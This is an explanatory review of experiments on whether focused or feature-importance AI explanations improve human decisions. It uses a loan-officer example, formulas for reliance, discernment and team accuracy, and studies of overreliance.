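# Focused AI explanations and the quality of human–AI decisions: the experimental evidence

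## How AI advice, explanations and reliance are defined and measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice all use it. Organisations keep a person involved largely because models make mistakes and a person may catch some of them. But a recommendation alone gives the person little help in judging whether the advice is wrong in a particular case. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for showing why a model gave its answer, have therefore proposed putting an explanation next to each recommendation. It is less clear how much the explanation should include. It can list the influence of every piece of information the model used, or only the few pieces that determined the recommendation. Either might improve people's judgement, or simply make them agree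 with the AI more often.

### The standard experiment

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers, with tasks ranging from loan approval and cancer images to the food preferences of fictional aliens. The studies share a set-up in which a person sees a case, receives an AI recommendation and decides whether to follow it. The experimenter knows the correct answer, assigns people at random to different displays and compares their decisions.

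In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, participants predicted whether a student would complete a degree or drop out. They submitted a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion with or without an explanation, and then submitted a final choice. They did this for fifteen students and never learned whether they were right, because feedback might have changed their trust in the AI during the study.

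Most participants in such experiments are laypeople. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used novices, many working on tasks outside their expertise. Seven of the 22 simulated the AI instead of building one. When professionals take part, they often decide on written or pictured cases instead of live ones, in what is called a vignette study.

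### One loan application, three displays

Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an invented applicant whose file lists eleven features, including income, the share of available credit in use, the months since the last late payment and the number of outstanding loans. The AI recommends rejection.

A bare recommendation gives the AI's answer, such as "Reject", without an explanation. Experiments differ in whether they also show a confidence score, such as 82%. In the loan-approval study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), the group without explanations saw the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. A confidence score already gives people a reason to doubt some recommendations more than others, so an explanation can add less than it would to a recommendation shown alone.

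A feature-importance explanation shows how much each of the eleven features pushed the AI towards or away from its answer. The officer might see a long bar towards rejection for credit use, a shorter one for a recent late payment, a bar in the other direction for income, and eight small bars for the remaining features. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods for computing these values. SHAP is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages how much the prediction changes when a feature is added, over all the orders in which the features could be added. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's prediction for each, fits a simple model to those predictions, and uses that model's weights as the importance values. For text, importance is usually shown by colouring the words.

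A feature-importance bar chart shows how strongly the present value of each feature counted, but not how far the score would move if that value changed. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) showed participants such a chart for an applicant called Alex and asked, among other things, what he could change to reach a certain score. One answer option was that the explanation did not allow them to tell.

A focused explanation shows or stresses only what matters most to the decision. For this applicant it could read, "Reject, because the applicant uses 78% of the available credit and paid late two months ago." The loan-approval study used something similar, a short rule from a method called Anchor, which looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the model's answer the same whatever the values of the other features. Papers call such explanations selective, partial, sparse, concise or contrastive,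 but use these terms inconsistently.

### Four ways to focus

The simplest way to focus an explanation is to show fewer features. The designer keeps the two or three with the longest bars and drops the rest, which requires no knowledge of the reader.

A designer can also pick the features that the user finds relevant. A loan officer who judges applicants by income and job history would see the AI's weights for those two, even if another feature had a larger weight. The designer has to find out which features matter to the user, for example by asking. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), another loan experiment, had participants name the three features that most influenced each decision, though it did this to study their criteria, not to shorten the display.

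A display that stresses information the user is missing does nearly the opposite. If the officer has surely noticed the high credit use, it highlights the late payment on the second page of the file. This requires guessing what the officer already knows or would have decided alone. A contrastive explanation can supply the missing information when it answers the question the officer would ask, such as why this applicant is rejected when a similar one last week was not.

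The last way is to show only part of the reasoning, or only the source evidence. The officer might see one step of the AI's argument, or the bank statement line that records the late payment, and would have to draw the conclusion alone. This suits systems that produce or quote text better than systems that produce charts.

A designer can carry out most of these by deletion or by emphasis, which are different treatments. Deleting nine of the eleven bars gives the officer less to read but also less to check. If the advice was based on something absurd, such as the applicant's postcode, and that bar was deleted, the officer has lost the clue that the advice was bad. Colouring two bars and leaving nine in grey keeps every clue on the screen and changes only what the officer looks at first. When a shortened display alters people's decisions, the cause may be the missing content, the reduced reading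 or the emphasis on what remains. An experiment that only highlights can rule out missing content as the cause.

### The four outcomes and team accuracy

With two possible answers, every case ends in one of four ways. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that the person accepts, and b the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The table gives each outcome's share of all cases.

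| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct decision: p·a | Wrong decision, underreliance: p(1 − a) |
| AI is wrong | Wrong decision, overreliance: (1 − p)b | Correct decision: (1 − p)(1 − b) |

Reliance, meaning how often the final decision follows the AI, is the sum of the left-hand column. Discernment is a − b. It equals 1 for someone who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong, and 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, adds up the two correct cells:

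T = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

The formula needs two options. A doctor choosing among five diagnoses can reject the AI's wrong one and still pick another wrong one.

Suppose an explanation raises the share of right advice that loan officers accept (a) from 0.85 to 0.90, and the share of wrong advice they accept (b) from 0.50 to 0.65. Discernment then falls from 0.35 to 0.25. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 files, officers who see only the recommendation accept 68 of the 80 right recommendations and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 78 correct decisions. With the explanation, they accept 72 and reject 7, which makes 79. Team accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.79 even though the officers have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI is right in only 60 files, the explanation reduces the number of correct decisions from 71 to 68.

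The break-even lies where the gain on right advice equals the loss on wrong advice: 0.05·p = 0.15·(1 − p), which gives p = 0.75. More generally it is the rise in b divided by the sum of the two rises. The explanation and the officers' response to it are identical on either side of that line. (The calculation holds a and b fixed while p changes. Real people may accept more from an AI that they find reliable.)

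Rearranging the formula shows where the extra correct decision came from. With R for reliance and D for discernment,

T = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·R + 2p(1 − p)·D

At p = 0.8, the rise in reliance from 0.78 to 0.85 adds 0.042 to team accuracy, and the fall in discernment subtracts 0.032. When the AI is right more than half the time, the reliance term is positive, so greater agreement with its advice pushes team accuracy up. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove the limiting case in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*: for people with no discernment, expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they accept. Higher team accuracy alone therefore does not show better judgement, because it can also come from deference, which is a rise in acceptance without a rise in discernment.

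*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain in accuracy that came mostly from people deferring to the AI more. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw a single recommendation. Another also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. The second group accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but also wrong advice (64.6% against 56.2%). Discernment, the difference between the two acceptance rates, was therefore similar, at 12.8 points against 11.6, and by the rearranged formula about 4.6 of the 5.1 points of extra accuracy came from agreeing more. The figures for wrong advice are less certain, because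 only a quarter of the cases involved it and the test across all four displays in the experiment found no detectable difference in how often people accepted it.

Both groups would also have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have given them 75% accuracy. Complementary performance means that the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. In the loan example with p = 0.8, the officers make 79 correct decisions, just short of the AI's 80. To beat the AI, people must overturn more of its errors than of its correct answers, and in a short experiment they may do so by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if the AI is right in seven of ten cases and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations at random, the person beats the AI about 18% of the time.

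Reliance alone is no more informative than accuracy alone. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, team accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person rejects. Readers need a and b separately, but published studies do not always report both. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance.

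The experimenter also chooses p. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) trained a model that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, then selected reviews so that participants got wrong advice half the time. At p = 0.5, the reliance term drops out of the rearranged formula, so team accuracy depends on discernment alone. This gives a clean test of judgement, but the resulting accuracy figures do not carry over to a workplace where the same model is wrong in about one case in seven.

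### Numerical estimates and the first answer

Some decisions are numbers: a price, a sales forecast, the probability that a borrower defaults. Accepting and rejecting are then matters of degree, and researchers measure the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the person's first estimate to the AI's that the revision covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

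A loan officer who puts the risk of default at 10%, sees the AI's estimate of 30% and settles on 15% has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. This measure is unreliable when the two estimates start close together, because a small revision can then produce a very large weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, therefore excluded cases with a gap below five units and limited the remaining weights to the range from 0 to 1. It found weights of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. Like reliance in yes-or-no tasks, these weights measure how far people moved toward the advice, not whether they moved closer to the truth. To measure accuracy, the experimenter has to compare the weights given to good and bad advice, or people's errors before and after they received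 it.

Weight of advice cannot be calculated without a first estimate, and a first answer is useful in yes-or-no tasks too. Without one, an officer who would have rejected the applicant anyway, and whose AI also recommends rejection, counts as having accepted the advice although it changed nothing. This is Schemmer and colleagues' main objection to plain acceptance rates. The judge-advisor framework, from older research on human advice, addresses the problem by having a "judge" answer, hear from an "advisor" and answer again. The experimenter can then look only at the cases where the first answer and the advice differed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two measures separate names. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice, and the switch fraction is how often people adopt the advice after first disagreeing with it.

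Schemmer and colleagues define two measures for cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep after wrong advice. The a and 1 − b in the formula above also include cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so a study can report quite different levels on the two sets of measures. Researchers have not settled which set to prefer.

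*Beyond AI advice* (2026) used a control group to estimate acceptance of advice where participants' first answers weren't recorded. If 40% of people without AI disagree with the recommendation on a given case, and only 20% of those who see it do, disagreement has fallen by half and the estimated acceptance rate is 0.5. This method measures acceptance only for groups, not for individual participants.

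Studies usually ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. However, people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment that had been run with and without this step, and found that participants followed the AI less, and were less accurate, when they had to answer first. Many workplaces also lack this step; a loan officer, for example, may see the AI's recommendation as soon as they open the file.

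## Why a focused explanation might help, do nothing or mislead

Cutting an explanation to its key factors may change how much of the AI's right advice people accept, and how much of its wrong advice. Researchers have proposed three main reasons. The explanation may contain something the person didn't know or would have overlooked. It may make the advice easier to check. Or the AI may look competent simply because it gives an explanation.

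### The information account

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much better people decide when they have it. Their yardstick is an imaginary ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely each outcome is given any combination of case details and AI answer, and who always takes the action with the best expected result. They prove that such a person gains nothing from an explanation that a program computes from the case and the AI's answer. With R for the best average result attainable from the information in brackets,

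R(case, answer, explanation) = R(case, answer)

A SHAP chart, for example, is the output of a fixed calculation. Anyone who has the inputs could, in principle, work out the chart themselves, so it gives them no new evidence about whether a borrower will default. If they also have all the information the AI had about the borrower, even its recommendation is redundant.

Real loan officers overlook late payments and misjudge how much credit use matters. On this account, an explanation helps only by making up for such lapses, so a focused explanation that repeats what the officer already considered should change nothing, however well the designer chose the factors. The proof assumes that the officer has all the AI's inputs, though, so an explanation can also help if the AI used data the officer cannot see, such as a transaction history.

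The room for improvement differs between tasks, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate it from the decisions people make without an explanation. They reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements had missed. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one.

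A focused explanation should then show what people leave unused, which is not always what the AI weighted most. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for such gaps in an experiment on deepfakes, videos that a neural network has altered. They compared seven features of the videos, such as blurriness, darkness and a flickering face. The flickering face was the feature that people had left most unused and that the AI had used most fully. Seeing the AI's bare prediction narrowed the gap but did not close it, so an explanation that pointed to the flicker would have had something to add. (*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) builds a feature-importance display, ILIV-SHAP, on the same idea.)

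The number of factors an explanation needs depends on the reader. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also tested explanations that listed one to five internal features of a language model, to help decision-makers judge whether its training data had included toxic comments. For the ideal decision-maker, features beyond the third added no value. The less-than-ideal decision-makers gained nothing from one or two features, but their accuracy rose by two points with three features, three points with four and four points with five. These decision-makers were simulated by another language model and were not people, but the result is a reason not to choose an explanation's length by its information content alone.

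Readers also need knowledge of the task to check an explanation against. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues that without it, people can learn from an explanation how the model decides, but not where it goes wrong. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes two kinds of useful knowledge. The first is about relevance, such as a loan officer knowing that an applicant's shoe size should not matter. The second is about mechanism, such as knowing that a higher income should not count towards rejection. An officer's knowledge of job histories is of little use if the shortened explanation leaves job history out.

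### The checking account

An explanation has no effect if nobody reads it, even if it contains the decisive fact. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice people make by weighing effort against reward. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's advice, or accept it unchecked.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of loan files, checking catches 80% of its errors, and each caught error is worth $1 to the officer. The expected gain from checking one file is

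0.10 × 0.80 × $1 = $0.08

If checking takes 10 cents' worth of time and effort, the officer loses 2 cents on every check and does better by accepting all the advice. If a shorter explanation cuts the cost to 5 cents, the officer gains 3 cents per check. An officer who responds to this incentive starts checking, and the share of wrong advice accepted falls from 100% to 20%. Team accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, provided the officer never rejects right advice.

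An explanation changes whether the officer checks only if it lowers the cost of checking from above 8 cents to below it. Cutting the cost from 20 cents to 10 leaves the officer accepting everything, and cutting it from 5 cents to 2 helps someone who was checking anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues use this reasoning to account for many experiments in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance. In a reading-comprehension task, working through the AI's written argument takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so people have little reason to do it. The team predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance more on harder tasks, and that overreliance would fall when explanations were easier to understand or correct answers paid more. Their experiments with mazes broadly supported these predictions.

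The break-even cost of a check depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often checking raises false alarms. If the AI is wrong in only 5% of files, checking gains 4 cents per file, so even the 5-cent check no longer pays. If the AI is wrong in 10% of files, but checking also leads the officer to reject 5% of right recommendations at a cost of $1 each, those rejections cost 0.90 × 0.05 × $1 = 4.5 cents per file and reduce the gain from 8 cents to 3.5.

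People may also catch fewer errors with a shorter explanation. Suppose checking the full chart costs the officer 6 cents and catches 80% of the AI's errors, while checking the short version costs 2 cents and catches 50%. The officer earns 2 cents per file with the full chart and 3 with the short one, but the short one raises the share of errors that get through from 20% to 50%. Those errors may harm the bank, the applicant or a later colleague.

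People can also check for a longer or shorter time, which Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models for AI-written drafts. Let q be the share of drafts with an error and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. A missed error costs c minutes later on and a found one costs R minutes to repair. The best checking time is

V = κ · ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

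and checking isn't worthwhile if q is below q†. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, q† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each for about 12 minutes, and errors remain in 0.85% of them. An explanation that halved κ would cut the checking time to about 8 minutes and halve the share of drafts with a remaining error. A more accurate AI, by contrast, would save time but let just as many errors through, until it became good enough not to check at all.

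People act on the error rate they believe, which may be wrong. In this model, someone who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does lets ten times as many errors through, as long as they still check at all. Lijo has no human data, but he tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short business briefs. When he gave it an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than it did with the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none. This test doesn't show how people would respond, but the same mechanism would make an explanation harmful if it raised their trust in the AI by more than it reduced the effort of checking.

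### Explanations that let people verify the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) make the stronger claim that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They argue that, for a single decision, it matters much less whether an explanation describes the AI's reasoning faithfully.

If an AI claims that a maze has a way out, a person without an explanation has to solve the maze to check the claim. If the explanation shows the route, they only have to follow it. The same kind of display can work in one task and fail in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for the special effects doesn't show that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

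Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five results where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone, which is called complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 results showed complementary performance, and in those three it also occurred when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were published, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

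Fok and Weld's argument implies that an explanation must include whatever is needed to prove the AI's answer, which may be more than the one fact that "explains" it. They suggest that a line covering 90% of the route through a maze would probably still help, because the person can find the rest. But if the maze has three exits and the question is which is closest, they expect the shortest route to the AI's chosen exit to fail as an explanation, because the person has no other routes to compare it with. They expect showing the shortest routes to all three exits to succeed.

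Most loan decisions do not allow this kind of proof. An officer can confirm that the applicant paid late, but no document in the file proves that he will default. The AI may be wrong even when it gives a credible reason. It may also give a bad reason for correct advice, and an officer who spots the bad reason may then reject the advice. Even a more careful officer has to assess the application from scratch.

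Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree that an explanation must let people verify the answer. They argue that it can be useful without revealing the answer if it leads people to make better use of what they already know. A note that the AI is unreliable for self-employed applicants doesn't show whether it is wrong about a particular one, but it could prompt an officer to rely on an interview instead. The disagreement comes partly from different goals. Fok and Weld ask when a human–AI team outperforms both the person and the AI alone, while Guo, Ustun and Hullman count any improvement in decisions, which is easier to achieve.

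### The cue account

People may respond to the presence of an explanation without weighing its content. In a social psychology experiment, a researcher asked people in a library if she could use the copying machine before them. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which didn't explain why she should go first.

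*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same thing with software. Thirty participants used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and how certain it was. The last ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The empty explanation for the meals was that the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it.

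On a scale from 1 to 5, the median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. Participants also rated the empty explanations as about right in scope and content. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Those who chose it after an empty explanation said they had put the algorithm's recommendation above the mother's tastes.

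With ten people per group, this is only weak evidence. If empty explanations had no effect, a gap as large as zero against four would still occur about 9% of the time. All the participants had a background in IT, and little was at stake. The salad was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong advice, so the choices measure reliance but not overreliance. Eiband and colleagues usefully suggest that later experiments include a group that sees an empty explanation. If a real explanation does no better than an empty one, its content cannot be causing the effect.

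The deceptive-review experiment that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed included such a group, whose members saw highlights on randomly chosen words. Their accuracy rose by 7 points, compared with 10 for the real highlights, and the margins of error overlapped. Random highlights carry no information about the review, but the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so the gain could have come from participants agreeing with it more often. Expertise may not protect people from this either. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which experts on knowledge graphs, the linked databases that some AI systems draw on, sometimes trusted wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking diagrams.

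A cue can also change how much people check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one of them wrote. These correlations do not establish that trust caused participants to use the evidence less. But if a tidy two-line explanation makes the AI seem reliable, an officer who weighs the effort of checking against its benefits will expect fewer errors and see less reason to look for them.

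On the cue account, shortening an explanation should do little to weaken its effect on whether people accept the AI's advice, since even one with no useful content may be enough. Brevity could strengthen the effect if people take it as a sign of confidence, or weaken it if more detail impresses them.

### How a cut can hide an error

The loan applicant described earlier uses 78% of his credit and paid late two months ago. In this example, the AI adds up risk points and recommends rejection if the total is above 50. His score starts at 30, the average applicant's score. Credit use adds 18 points, the late payment adds 12, income subtracts 10, the number of outstanding loans adds 4, and the other seven features together subtract 1. The total is 53, so the AI recommends rejection.

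But the applicant has one outstanding loan, and a clerk typed 11. With the correct number, that feature would have taken off 2 points instead of adding 4. The total would have been 47, and the AI would have recommended approval.

The focused explanation lists credit use and the late payment. It is short enough to check easily against the bank's records, but both items are true, so an officer who checks them will find nothing wrong and accept the wrong advice with more confidence than before. The full chart also has a small bar marked "Outstanding loans: 11", which an officer who has just talked to the applicant about his only loan might notice. The harm from leaving that bar out depends on how many officers would have read that far. If nobody reads past the third bar, leaving it out makes no difference, but if 30% would have noticed it and corrected the entry, leaving it out raises acceptance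 of the wrong recommendation from 70% to 100%.

The wrong number is still in the file, so the ideal decision-maker in the information account would be no worse off. But a real officer who has just seen two good reasons for rejection has less cause to read through the file.

How an explanation's features are chosen matters as much as its length. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that deliberately name only a few features. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and in practice lenders list no more than four. Official guidance suggests picking the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below average. A counterfactual explanation instead names a small change that would have reversed the decision. The paper focuses on what applicants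 learn, but the difference also matters to the officer. The first method could easily omit a feature that added only 4 points. A counterfactual explanation might read, "Approve if the applicant had four outstanding loans instead of 11", which would let the officer see the typing error.

Ranking features one at a time can also separate facts that matter only in combination. Guo, Hartline and colleagues give the extreme case of two coin flips and an outcome that depends on whether they match. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. In a loan file, an age of 26 and 20 years in the same job are each unremarkable, but no applicant can have both. A reader whose explanation shows only one of them could miss the contradiction.

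### What to look for in the experiments

More than one of these accounts can be true. A short explanation could point out an overlooked payment, save time and make the AI look competent, and an experiment would measure the combined effect. Researchers can separate the accounts by changing one thing at a time. Paying people more for correct answers should reduce overreliance if they weigh the effort of checking against the reward, but should do little if they respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Replacing the explanation's content with empty phrases should remove any benefit that came from information and leave the effect of having an explanation at all.

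Without such controls, results are often ambiguous. When Mishra and colleagues added written explanations to the advice in their used-car experiment, acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A weak cue would raise both figures, but a mixture of helpful information and misplaced trust might do the same. Mishra and colleagues warn against interpreting the result as evidence that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong.

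The table compares a focused explanation with a full feature-importance explanation of the same advice.

| Account | Effect of the cut | Acceptance of right advice | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Brings out a relevant fact that the person had overlooked | Rises | Falls |
| Information | Keeps only facts that the person already used | No change | No change |
| Information | Removes the clue to an error | Little change | Rises |
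| Checking | Brings the cost of checking below the expected gain | Little change, or a small fall from false alarms | Falls |
| Checking | Saves effort without crossing that line | No change | No change |
| Checking | Makes checks cheaper but less thorough for people who already checked | Little change | Rises |
| Cue | Makes the AI look more competent | Rises | Rises |
| Cue | Makes the AI look less competent | Falls | Falls |

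## Laboratory experiments: feature importance against a bare recommendation

In early experiments, people who saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation spotted fake reviews and predicted loan defaults better than people who worked alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was better at the task than the people were. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. People could therefore have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not the explanations helped.

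### An AI no better than the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, kept about 100 for each display in each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each task. In a pilot, unaided people were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. In the third task, participants answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. The AI scored 65% and unaided people 67%. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. In the review tasks, they also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

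One group worked without the AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the "top-one" explanation used LIME to highlight the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. The "top-two" explanation also highlighted, in a second colour, the words that counted towards the opposite answer. An "adaptive" explanation showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was below its median. The researchers found no program that could explain LSAT answers sensibly, so they wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book. The LSAT results therefore apply to written arguments, not feature importance.

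On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the top-one explanation were right 88% of the time. Both groups achieved complementary performance, meaning that they did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding the explanation made no detectable difference. The same was true of the other two tasks. Top-two explanations, adaptive explanations and phrases that a researcher had picked by hand did no better.

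Although these averages were flat, participants' behaviour changed. With top-one explanations for beer reviews and LSAT questions, they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a task with two options, this means that they accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. These changes offset each other in the team-accuracy formula, so the average barely moved. At p = 0.84, a 1-point rise in the acceptance of right advice adds 0.84 points to team accuracy, and a 5.25-point rise in the acceptance of wrong advice cancels that gain. Book reviews were an exception, as top-one explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong.

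The confidence score was also hard to improve on. For each kind of review, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was more confident and 18 of the 25 where it was less confident. The score alone therefore directed participants to the half of the reviews that contained seven of the AI's eight errors.

The top-one explanation is in one sense a focused explanation, because it leaves out the evidence against the AI's answer. In the pilot with beer reviews, it increased the acceptance of wrong advice more than the top-two explanation did. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the second colour in the top-two explanation prompted people to consider the other answer. Without it, someone could read the highlighted praise at the start of a review and overlook its negative ending. In the main experiment, showing both sides when the AI was unsure made people agree with it less on those reviews,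 but did not make them more accurate overall. The AI was right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so people who simply agreed less would have rejected more good advice than bad.

### Agreeing too often, or agreeing in the wrong cases

In Bansal and colleagues' results, people seem to have trusted the AI too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, tested that interpretation on the LSAT data. They separated the accuracy lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the accuracy lost by following it in the wrong cases.

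Suppose a loan officer and the AI disagree on 40 files. The AI is right on 24 of them and the officer on 16. Always following the AI would produce 24 correct decisions, and following it only on the 24 files where it is right would produce 40. The officer follows the AI on 28 files, 19 where it is right and 9 where it is wrong. She keeps her own answer on the other 12 and is right on 7 of them, for a total of 26 correct decisions.

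She is 14 decisions short of perfect. Now imagine someone who also follows the AI on 28 files but chooses them as well as possible. That person follows all 24 pieces of right advice and, to make up the number, 4 pieces of wrong advice, which leaves 36 correct decisions. So the officer loses 4 decisions by agreeing too often and 10 by agreeing on the wrong files. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of what a team could gain over the better of the two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person:

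reliance loss = (best possible − best at the person's level of reliance) / (best possible − better simple policy)

discrimination loss = (best at the person's level of reliance − actual) / (best possible − better simple policy)

Here the reliance loss is 4/16 = 0.25 and the discrimination loss is 10/16 ≈ 0.63. With real data, even an ideal decision-maker often knows only the probability of each outcome, so the best possible score is usually below 100%.

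In the LSAT data, participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, whichever display they saw. This over-reliance accounted for very little of their shortfall, most of which was discrimination loss. No explanation detectably reduced the loss from either source. The teams outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

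On this analysis, countering overreliance with a warning that the AI makes mistakes would recover little if the warning lowered trust across the board, because people would still accept the wrong recommendations. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people distinguish cases where the AI is likely to succeed from those where it is likely to fail. SHAP and LIME describe how the AI reached an answer in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. An explanation could instead describe how the AI's answers relate to the truth, as in the earlier example of a note that the AI is unreliable for self-employed applicants.

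Guo and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with deceptive hotel reviews. People who saw the AI's overall accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw highlighted words, but a smaller discrimination loss. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there is no obvious reason an overall figure should help anyone judge individual reviews. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. For example, a display that shows when the AI tends to fail may also change how much people trust it in general.

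### Easy and hard decisions

Whether feature importance can help people find an AI's errors may depend on how well they could have decided without the AI. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The AI's answer appeared above the text. For 97 participants, LIME also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that answer. The AI was right in 14 of 19 cases (73.7%), but participants were not told its accuracy or their own.

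The team measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. A biography scored 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if the answers were spread evenly over all five. The biographies that the AI got wrong ranged from about 0.1, where 92% of people agreed on an answer, to 0.66, where 47% did. The team kept only those on which most people in a pilot had disagreed with the AI, so that accepting its answer would usually be a sign of its influence.

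Highlights reduced overreliance on the easy biographies and not on the hard ones. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of accepting wrong advice without highlights, divided by the odds with them, are

odds ratio = 2.99 × 0.11^d

where d is the difficulty. The ratio is about 2.4 for the easiest biography, so people without highlights were clearly more likely to accept the wrong answer. It falls to 1 at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of unaided people agree on an answer. For the hardest biography it is 0.7, which means that people with highlights were somewhat more likely to be misled. The evidence is moderate. The change with difficulty only just passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.039), and separate comparisons for easy, medium and hard biographies found no detectable differences. Wrong advice also made people less accurate at every level of difficulty, with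 or without highlights.

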